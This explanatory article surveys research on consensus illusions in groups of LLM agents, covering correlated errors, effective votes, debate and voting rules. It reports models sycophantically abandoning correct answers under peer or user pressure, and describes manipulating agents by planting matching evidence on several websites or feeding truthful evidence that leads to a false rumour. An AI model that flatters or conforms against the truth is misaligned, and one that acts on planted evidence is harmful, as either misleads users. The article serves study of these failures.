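# Consensus illusion and other collective failures in populations of LLM agents

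## What is a consensus illusion?

A consensus illusion is agreement that looks like evidence for a claim but has some cause other than the claim being true. If three pupils copy one another's homework, a teacher can't tell from their matching answers whether the answer is right. Groups of AI agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also agree in a way that is no evidence of truth. This matters because many such groups decide what to output by checking whether their members agree.

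### Agents and groups of agents

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop with a task, a memory and usually tools, so that it can act as well as answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A system counts as multi-agent once its agents can affect what the others do or know, for example by sending messages or by reading and writing the same files. The agents can even be copies of one another. If a developer starts ten copies of one agent, each works from its own context and behaves as a separate member of the group.

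The simplest way to combine agents is a voting panel, in which several agents answer the same question separately and a program takes the most common answer. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read one another's answers and reasons, revise, and then vote or agree. Open networks have no such procedure, but agreement can still form without a vote. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, this can happen as agents with different owners read and reply to one another's posts. The word "population" covers all of these, from a panel of three to a network of thousands.

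Panels and debates rely on redundancy because checkers who work independently seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) finds this assumption behind a family of medical systems in which several model instances consult and vote on clinical questions, and an answer counts as reliable if the agents converge on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes designs that also use the speed of consensus as a control signal. If two agents agree quickly, they settle the item between them, and only contested items go to a larger group. Under that rule, when both agents make the same mistake on a question, no other agent checks their answer.

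### Agreement and correctness

Suppose a user asks three agents what year a town's bridge opened, and all three answer 1923. The bridge actually opened in 1932. That year is the ground truth, the correct answer regardless of what the agents say.

| | The group's answer is right (1932) | The group's answer is wrong (1923) |
|---|---|---|
| **All three agents agree** | Sound agreement, if the truth produced it | Consensus illusion |
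| **The agents disagree** | The majority is right, and the split prompts a check that was not needed | The majority is wrong, but the split warns the user |

The upper right cell is the clear case of a consensus illusion, and it is worse than the cell below it because the user gets no warning. The upper left cell can also include an illusion. If one agent guesses 1932 and the other two copy it, the group is right, but the three matching answers are no stronger evidence than the one guess.

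Experimenters often report a consensus rate, which is the share of groups whose members all end with the same answer, whether right or wrong. It counts every group in the top row of the table, regardless of column. A system can therefore have a consensus rate of 100% whether it is always right or always wrong. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that stopping once a majority agrees does not guarantee a good answer, since a majority may happen to reach the same wrong solution. The agreement also may not last, because agents that keep reading one another's reasoning can change their answers in the next round.

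The consensus rate is the right measure for conventions. A convention is a shared choice, such as a name for an object, that is neither true nor false and is useful only because others make it too. Agreement on a convention therefore cannot be an illusion in the sense above. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave groups of agents a similar task, in which they had to settle on one number and no agent preferred any number to another. The groups did not reliably agree even when no agent was trying to disrupt them, and larger groups did worse, mostly because the exchange stalled or ran out of time. So LLM agents can fail to agree when any answer would do, and still agree on a falsehood on another question.

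### Four routes to the same wrong answer

Three agents could all arrive at 1923 in quite different ways.

- **Shared error.** All three run on one model, which picked up 1923 from a misprint in its training text.
- **Conformity.** Two of the agents had 1932, saw the first agent's 1923, and switched because of the answer, without any reason for it.
- **Unshared information.** One agent had read a newspaper report that the bridge was still unfinished in 1930, and never mentioned it.
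- **Manufactured agreement.** Somebody who wanted 1923 to win put it on three websites, one for each agent to find.

Agents can make the same error without any contact with each other. Using models from different makers helps less than one might hope, since they also tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Conformity does need contact between agents. It shows up as a difference between an agent's private judgment, which it gives before seeing anything from its peers, and its final answer. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a clear example, in which seven agents, each able to read the other six, considered the false claim that spiders run toward people for protection when they sense danger. The agents disagreed at first, but by the third round all seven had accepted the claim. The process doesn't need a confident agent to start it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for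 Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the predecessor of the Gradient Institute report, describes chains of agents in which the consensus grows stronger at each step even though no agent had much confidence in the claim at first.

When information is unshared, a group can be wrong even though its members hold the fact that would have corrected it. Discussion should bring such facts out, but it can instead cause them to be dropped. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of a case among several agents and tracked which ones remained in the discussion after each round. In the worst condition, 72% of the relevant facts had dropped out after three rounds, while the agents' positions moved closer together.

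Manufactured agreement differs from the other three in that someone intends it, and that person can produce it without lying. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read the same feed of evidence and inferred on their own a connection that nobody had verified. Acceptance of the resulting rumour stayed above 50% both when the group took a majority vote and when a judge who could read the original material reviewed the case. The agents' differently worded explanations looked like separate confirmations, but they all rested on the same unverified connection.

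The routes mix in practice. The first few agents can agree because they share an error, and the rest because they conform. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts recorded runs by what went wrong. Of 2,677 runs with a faulty group decision, 1,913 involved premature consensus. In 1,053 runs, the agents agreed because others agreed, grew more confident by reinforcing one another, or treated the consensus itself as evidence. These counts cover only failures, so they don't give a rate for multi-agent systems in general, but they suggest that unchecked agreement is a common way for such systems to fail.

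Reid and colleagues draw the distinctions differently. They use the term "false consensus" for cases where agents working on a task come to agree on an incorrect conclusion and reinforce it, and they trace two pathways to it. The structural pathway is what they call model monoculture: agents with the same base model, training heritage or prompts make correlated errors, so they don't provide the redundancy that the designer was counting on. The dynamic pathway is conformity bias. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, this agreeableness carries over to interactions with other agents, and each agent that joins the apparent majority increases the pressure on the next agent to conform.

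These two pathways match the first two routes. Unshared information appears elsewhere in their scheme, among communication failures, where a sender leaves something out and the receiver fills the gap instead of asking. Manufactured agreement does not fit either pathway well, because their account of false consensus concerns systems in which one organisation runs every agent, while manufactured agreement involves an outsider planting evidence. The structural/dynamic split is still useful to a designer. For example, hiding the agents' answers from one another until all have voted blocks the dynamic pathway but not the structural one.

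### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers have not agreed on a name for these failures, and the terms in use do not all refer to the same thing. One source of confusion is whether the group has to be wrong for a term to apply.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) formally defines "false consensus". Take a false claim m, and let S(t) measure how widely the agents have adopted m by round t. The system has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a preset threshold τ, between 0 and 1, and stays there for a set number of rounds. Unlike the consensus rate, this definition allows a few holdouts but requires the agreement to last. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses its title phrase for one way this can happen, in which a single agent makes an unsupported claim and others repeat and endorse it until the error becomes collective.

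*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "phantom consensus" for agents that converge in public on an answer their own recorded private judgments do not support. The paper's agents first decide alone, then read vague comments attributed to peers, then decide again and estimate what those peers privately think. These estimates are often wrong.

A "consistency illusion" can occur even when the answer is correct. In Wang and Yang's example, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give mutually exclusive accounts of how it works, so at least two of the accounts are false. Arguably, the agents still agree because the answer is true, since the models presumably learned it from sound medical texts. But their explanations conflict, so they can't be counted as three confirmations. Wan and colleagues use "deliberative illusion"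 for a problem that arises on contested moral and political questions, some of which may have no correct answer. They object that agents agree more while the facts they agree over become fewer.

"Herding" refers to a process that is not necessarily bad. *Herd Behavior* (2025) studies how an agent's confidence in itself and in its peers affects whether it switches its answer, and concludes that a well-judged amount of conformity can improve a group's work. Conformity helps when a mistaken agent defers to peers who are right.

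The "false consensus effect" in psychology is different. It is a person's tendency to overestimate how many others share their view, and it can occur whether or not there is a consensus. A group in a consensus illusion may know exactly what its members think but be wrong about the matter they agree on. Phantom consensus is closer to the psychological effect because it also involves misjudging what others think, but the error is typically the opposite one, in which an agent believes its peers disagree with it when privately they do not.

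### What people make of agents that agree

A consensus illusion would do little damage if readers discounted agreement among agents. The best direct evidence on whether they do is an experiment with 127 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers report it in full in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and summarise it in a short paper from April 2026, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*.

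Each participant judged two statements. One was informative, meaning that it had a correct answer ("Koalas belong to the bear family"). The other was normative, a matter of values or preference, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read four rounds of messages from three GPT-4o agents and rated both again after each round.

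The agents took sides based on the participant's first answer, not the facts, so a participant who began with the right answer could face three agents arguing for a falsehood. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two supported the participant. The diffusion condition began the same way, but the two supporters then switched sides, one in the third round and one in the fourth.

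On factual statements, people's opinions moved most in the majority group, where all three agents opposed them. Lee and Lee report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The majority group's opinions moved further than the diffusion group's after every round, with g between 0.68 and 1.06, and further than the minority group's in the last two rounds, with g of 0.67 and 0.75. On questions of value, the differences between conditions were very small, with g at most 0.15. People seem to have treated the agents as a source of information on factual topics, such as koalas, but not on questions of value, such as tipping. This is reasonable, but it leaves them most open to influence on questions where they can end up factually wrong.

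These effect sizes measure how far opinions moved in either direction. When direction is taken into account, the conditions did not differ reliably on either type of statement. Of the 41 people who faced a united front on a factual statement, 10 moved consistently against their first opinion, 7 moved consistently further in its direction, and 24 went back and forth. At some point 46% of them crossed to the other side of the scale, compared with 26% in the minority condition and 37% in the diffusion condition, but differences of that size could be due to chance in groups this small. On value questions, only about one person in ten crossed over in any condition.

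The short paper also reports that majority consensus inflates confidence, but its supporting figures (g of 0.67 to 0.80) again measure the size of the change, and in the full analysis the majority group's net rise in confidence was not reliably larger than the other groups'. The increase was clearer for diffusion, where people who watched the agents come to agree one by one ended up more confident about factual statements than people who faced a steady lone dissenter (g = 0.77).

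Three opposing agents also present more counter-arguments than one does, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of their agreement from the effect of the additional arguments.

Participants rated the agents in the majority condition as much less trustworthy than those in the minority condition, though this may partly reflect dislike of being contradicted by everyone. Some suspected that the unanimity was staged. "It looked coordinated or scripted," one wrote; "why is no one raising a counterpoint?"

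## When is agreement between models evidence that they are right?

When models answer a question separately, they cannot copy each other, so conformity cannot explain why they agree. They can still agree because they share an error, as when three agents all get a bridge's date from the same misprint. The value of agreement as evidence therefore depends on how often the models err and how often they make the same error.

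### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and has two conditions:

1. Each voter is right more than half the time.
2. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether the others are mistaken.

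If both hold, the chance of a correct majority rises toward certainty as the panel grows.

If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 25 voters, that rises to 98%. But when each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 38% of the time with nine voters and 31% with 25.

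The first condition is stricter than it looks, because a model's accuracy varies widely between questions and its average doesn't show this. A model that is right 70% of the time overall may get most questions right on nearly every attempt and the rest wrong on nearly every attempt. Copies of the model will then vote almost unanimously, whether right or wrong, and adding copies makes a wrong majority more likely on the questions the model usually gets wrong.

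Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared error on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and mid-sized models. On any one question, copies of the same model scattered independently around that model's typical answer. But the typical answer was usually off, and averaging can't remove an error that every copy shares. Using a team of thirty copies instead of one reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

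### Effective votes

Statisticians can express how much a panel loses when its members err together. If each vote scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and every voter is right with probability p, then a single vote has variance p(1 − p). The average correlation between two voters' errors, r, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the voters always err together. The average covariance between two voters is then r × p(1 − p).

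To get the variance of the panel's average vote, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, and divide by n²:

variance of the average = p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is above zero, this doesn't shrink to nothing as the panel grows. It levels off at p(1 − p)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. A panel of m independent voters has variance p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the actual panel:

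effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine voters count as nine independent votes when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.3 no panel, however large, counts as more than about 3.3 votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, applies the formula to repeated attempts by one model. At r = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes. Prompting each attempt to use a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not help.

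The formula matches variances, so it doesn't directly give the panel's accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit on accuracy for a simple case in which a hidden factor, such as how misleading a question is, pushes all the models towards error. If each model is right 70% of the time and the models' hidden tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.5, the majority vote is still wrong about 23% of the time, even with infinitely many models.

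### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority label as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

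All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label.

The nine judges' agreement was still some evidence that they were right. They were unanimously right on 290 pairs and unanimously wrong on 29, odds of ten to one, compared with below three to one for the majority vote overall. But if nine judges of this quality were independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with 9.1% for these nine.

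Kohli tested whether the judges erred together because some sentence pairs are ambiguous enough to mislead any set of judges. The test simulated judges who erred independently but had the same error patterns as the real ones at each of three levels of difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72%, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap. This method could miss some of the difficulty, because the pairs that divide people may not be the ones that mislead models. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

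Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the models' answers barely changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Two further sets of sentence pairs and a test in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies gave between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

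### Different makers, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in hundreds of models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

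Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using better models may therefore improve a panel less than hoped, because the errors that remain as models improve may be the ones they share.

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kim and colleagues simulated its effect on hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

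Part of the similarity seems to come from how developers train chatbots. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions. In separate runs, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two copies of the same model and 0.40 between two different models. The paper also compared models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that people or other raters prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. For the 70-billion-parameter version it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, even though accuracy also improved, from 68% to 78%.

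The same researchers had copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether the market had five copies or forty. A single copy scored 70%. The copies could see the current price, so they were not fully separate, but the separate runs gave a similar correlation.

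Mixing models from different families is the usual advice, and it does lower the correlation. The benefit can still be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

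If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%, because much of the overlap comes from the error rates. Gorbett and colleagues found a drop in correlation of about this size when they paired models across families, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

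When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Three other models also beat the vote. Among the models that got a given question wrong, an average of 87% picked the same wrong option.

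At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, fifteen people guessing at random would include at least one correct guess 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' interpretation that the group collectively "knows" the answer and voting fails to extract it.

### Polling for truthfulness

Majority voting might simply be too crude, and a cleverer rule might find the truth in the same set of answers. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this on questions for which no automatic check of the answer is available. They used five open models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters and the largest with 235 billion, and four sets of yes/no questions:

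- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense
- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended

They sampled 25 answers per model for each question, and also pooled the five models' answers into a panel of 125 votes. They compared five rules for choosing an answer. The first chose the majority answer, the second chose the most confident answer, and the third weighted votes by confidence. The other two also used each model's predictions of how the other models would vote. One gave more weight to answers that the models expected to be popular. The other, known as "surprisingly popular", chose the answer that got more votes than the models predicted.

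The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that turns out to be more common than the crowd predicted, and it can work well with people. Suppose that when a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 80% wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the others to agree. The remaining 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that most people will get it wrong, so they predict 80% for yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% said yes, so "no" was more common than predicted, and the rule correctly picks it. The method depends on a minority who know the answer and also foresee the majority's mistake.

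None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. On BoolQ, single answers and majority votes of 25 answers were both right 61% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as a coin toss. On the expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models were much better at predicting what other models would say than at judging what was correct, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

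With 100 questions or fewer per set, the margins of error are around eight to ten percentage points, so these tests could easily miss a gain of a few points. The expert questions are also a harsh test, because the exam's creators kept only those that leading models of the time had failed. On the common-sense questions, voting seemed to cut three models' accuracy by about 23 points. But voting can only do that much harm if a model is close to evenly split on many questions, and then the majority answer should often change when the sampling is repeated. It changed in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers resampled with different randomness, so the drop may partly reflect how they scored the answers.

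In a further experiment, the researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must also share some arbitrary tendencies.

The conference version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests treating agreement as a possible warning that a question needs further checking, such as a search for evidence or human review.

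### The case for a jury of models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and the task was to pick the best. A "jury" of models from different families solved each problem separately, without seeing the candidates, and the candidate whose final answer matched the most jurors' answers won. The paper mainly compares this method with verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions.

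The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method picked a correct candidate. AIME and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Problem set | Most common of the 12 answers | Best of four trained verifiers | Jury | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 95.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
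| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

The jury matched or beat every verifier on every set, with no training and no labelled answers. Its lead over the best verifier on MATH-500 and GPQA could be due to chance, so it is safer to say that it was as good as the best verifier, not better. That is still impressive, because the jury only compares final answers, while the verifiers read the full solutions.

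Unanimity was also strong evidence that an answer was right in mathematics. Four models agreed on the answer to 85% of MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

Liu also offers a formula for when to trust the jury. It uses the models' average accuracy, the correlation r between their errors, and a third quantity, s, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer instead of some stray one. For a jury of M models,

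chance that all agree on a wrong answer = s^M × chance that all M are wrong

Suppose four models are each right half the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In Liu's model, all four are then wrong on about 27% of questions. If only one wrong answer is possible, s is 1 and they agree on it about 27% of the time. If half of their wrong answers are stray ones, s is 0.5 and they agree on a wrong answer about 1.7% of the time (27% × 0.5⁴), even though the correlation is the same.

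A fuller version of the formula, which allows for several popular wrong answers, predicted the accuracy of the jury's vote to within 2.8 percentage points on average across seven problem sets.

### Why the results differ

Liu credits the jury's success to models from different families making different errors, but low correlation can't be the whole explanation. The correlation between jurors from different families was 0.47, higher than the 0.39 in Kohli's panel. By the effective-votes formula, Liu's four jurors were equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

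The more important difference seems to be how the wrong answers are spread. A mathematics problem with a free-form answer has countless wrong answers, and models that make different mistakes seldom reach the same one. The nine independent voters from the earlier example, who are each right 45% of the time, produce a correct majority on a yes/no question 38% of the time. If every wrong answer is different, though, the correct answer needs only two votes to come first, and it gets them 96% of the time.

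Agreement is the weakest evidence on yes/no questions, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless describe these questions as the most favourable setting for polling, since votes are easy to count. Models could be wrong in different ways in Kohli's study, where judges had two wrong labels to choose from, and on the Colombian law questions, which had three wrong options, although one was usually more tempting than the others.

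Models can make the same errors even when they answer in free form. A shared habit or assumption led to the wrong answer on four of the GPQA questions that Liu's panel got unanimously wrong. On one, all four models gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Fermi questions also allow any number as an answer, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

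The diversity of the models matters too, but how much depends on the task. On AIME 2024, Liu found that a panel of different models beat repeated samples of one equally accurate model by 12 to 17 points. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the advantage almost disappeared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks tested, usually by about one per hundred questions or less. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per hundred questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer. Diversity there mainly led the models to disagree on questions where they would otherwise have agreed on a wrong answer,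 which is still useful if someone follows up on the disagreement.

The findings conflict partly because some researchers compare the group with its average member and others with its best. In the Colombian study, the 15 models averaged about 75% and their vote scored 84%, which was much better than a typical member but clearly worse than the best one. Liu acknowledges that the jury does not beat its strongest member when its members differ widely in ability. A user who already knows which model is best is often better off using that model. But finding out requires questions with known answers, and without them a vote protects against picking a bad model.

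The choice of comparison matters especially for Brenne and Meske (2026). *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* tests "swarms" of models on eight tasks, such as estimating the cost of rebuilding New York's subway or a company's future share price. They pooled 30 estimates from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pooled average had a smaller error than the typical individual estimate on all eight tasks, by up to 37 percentage points.

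However, the error of an average can never be larger than the average of the individual errors. The two are equal when the estimates are all too high or all too low, and otherwise the error of the average is smaller. An improvement on all eight tasks was therefore close to guaranteed, and only its size is informative. The 37-point gain came from the subway question, where pooling cut the error from 110% to 72%, but Claude's individual estimates were off by only 42% on average. On five of the eight tasks, the average of one model's repeated estimates was more accurate than the pooled estimate, but the best model varied by task, and nobody could have known which to choose without the answers.

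Liu's formula similarly requires questions with known answers. The jury can vote without them, but its accuracy, error correlation and tendency to share wrong answers can only be measured on such questions. A few hundred from the same field are enough for a usable estimate.

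## What happens when agents see one another's answers?

Suppose an agent says that a bridge opened in 1932, reads that its two peers said 1923, and switches. A peer may have persuaded it with a good argument, such as one citing the date on a plaque. The agent may have conformed, switching only because it was in the minority. Or it might have switched anyway, because a language model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. The final answer looks the same in all three cases, so experimenters can distinguish the cases only by varying what the agent sees.

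### Three reasons for changing an answer

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, did this with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies first answered separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy then answered again in three parallel runs, which all started from its first answer:

- alone, with nothing from its peers
- with its peers' answers
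- with its peers' answers and their reasoning

This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer even when it reconsidered alone. In the other 3,277 cases, it kept its answer when alone, but in 960 of these (29.3%) it switched to a peer's answer when it saw only the answers, which Hao and colleagues count as conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer both alone and when it saw only the answers, but switched to a peer's answer when it could read the reasoning.

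When agents saw their peers' answers, 47% changed, but more than half of those also changed in the solitary run. Without this control, the peers would have appeared to cause all of the changes.

Even 29.3% is probably too high, because an agent that keeps its answer in its one solitary run can still change it by chance in another, and some of those chance changes will match a peer's answer. Solitary changes also depend partly on the prompt, so they aren't purely random. On a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 16.7% of their answers when asked to reconsider and 8.8% when neutrally asked to answer again. The rate also depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

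Conformity did slightly more good than harm in this experiment. It corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases. The changes that required reasoning were no better. They corrected 146 wrong answers and made 166 right answers wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. So an argument that changes an agent's answer isn't necessarily a good one.

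A further test by Hao and colleagues supports this. They showed agents a wrong answer from a single peer, using cases where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible false argument. The same arguments raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Because of how the cases were chosen, these rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

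There is also some evidence that agents can tell better answers from worse ones. When agents could see their peers' reasoning and had equal numbers of peers on their side, those that were wrong switched to a right answer 40% of the time, and those that were right switched to a wrong one 32% of the time. But about half the wrong agents that kept an answer no peer shared had no peer with the right answer, so discussion among the five agents could hardly have corrected them.

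### Does conformity need a peer?

An agent that reads "Alice: the answer is B" sees both Alice's opinion and a statement that the answer is B. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated the effects of the two by removing the speaker. Six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions, read six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again.

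The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers when the lines named no speaker, 57.4% when the lines were attributed to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors. When simply asked to double-check, the models changed only 10.3%. Most of the apparent conformity was therefore a response to text that asserts an answer, whoever wrote it. The models also corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers when the text asserted the right one.

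In a group of agents, repetition can have the effect of a majority. Hu and Qu found that one line repeated several times could be more persuasive than the same answer from several named speakers. Larger and newer models may be less easily swayed, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model it tested. The models moved readily to an answer close to their own but hardly at all to a distant one, and ten peers often swayed them no more than five did.

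Unanimity matters more than the presence of other speakers. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-3-8B became much less accurate when the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. When their answers differed, adding more participants had little effect.

A related tendency is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whoever it is talking to. Whether a model gives up right answers or wrong ones more readily when challenged depends on the model and on the wording of the challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a model from Anthropic's Haiku line gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when the challenge sounded fairly confident, and did the reverse when the challenge only expressed doubt. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave up wrong answers more readily even under the confident challenge.

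### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use a simple mathematical model of an agent to argue that most of the benefit of multi-agent debate comes from the final vote and little from the discussion.

Suppose an agent keeps points for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. An agent with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one point for every answer it saw, including its own. If five such agents answer, three will be right on average, which brings the right answer's share from 3 out of 5 to 6 out of 10, still 60%. The share rises to 8 out of 10 if all five are right and falls to 4 out of 10 if only one is, but averaged over many debates it stays at 60%.

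More generally, let the agent have A points in total and be right with probability p, so that it has pA points for the right answer. If it sees n answers that are each right with an average probability of p, it expects to add pn more:

expected new probability = (pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

Mathematicians call a sequence like this, whose expected next value is always its current value, a martingale.

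The result depends on three assumptions:

1. The agent's uncertainty works like a tally of points.
2. The agent counts its peers' answers and gives a right answer no more weight than a wrong one.
3. The peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is.

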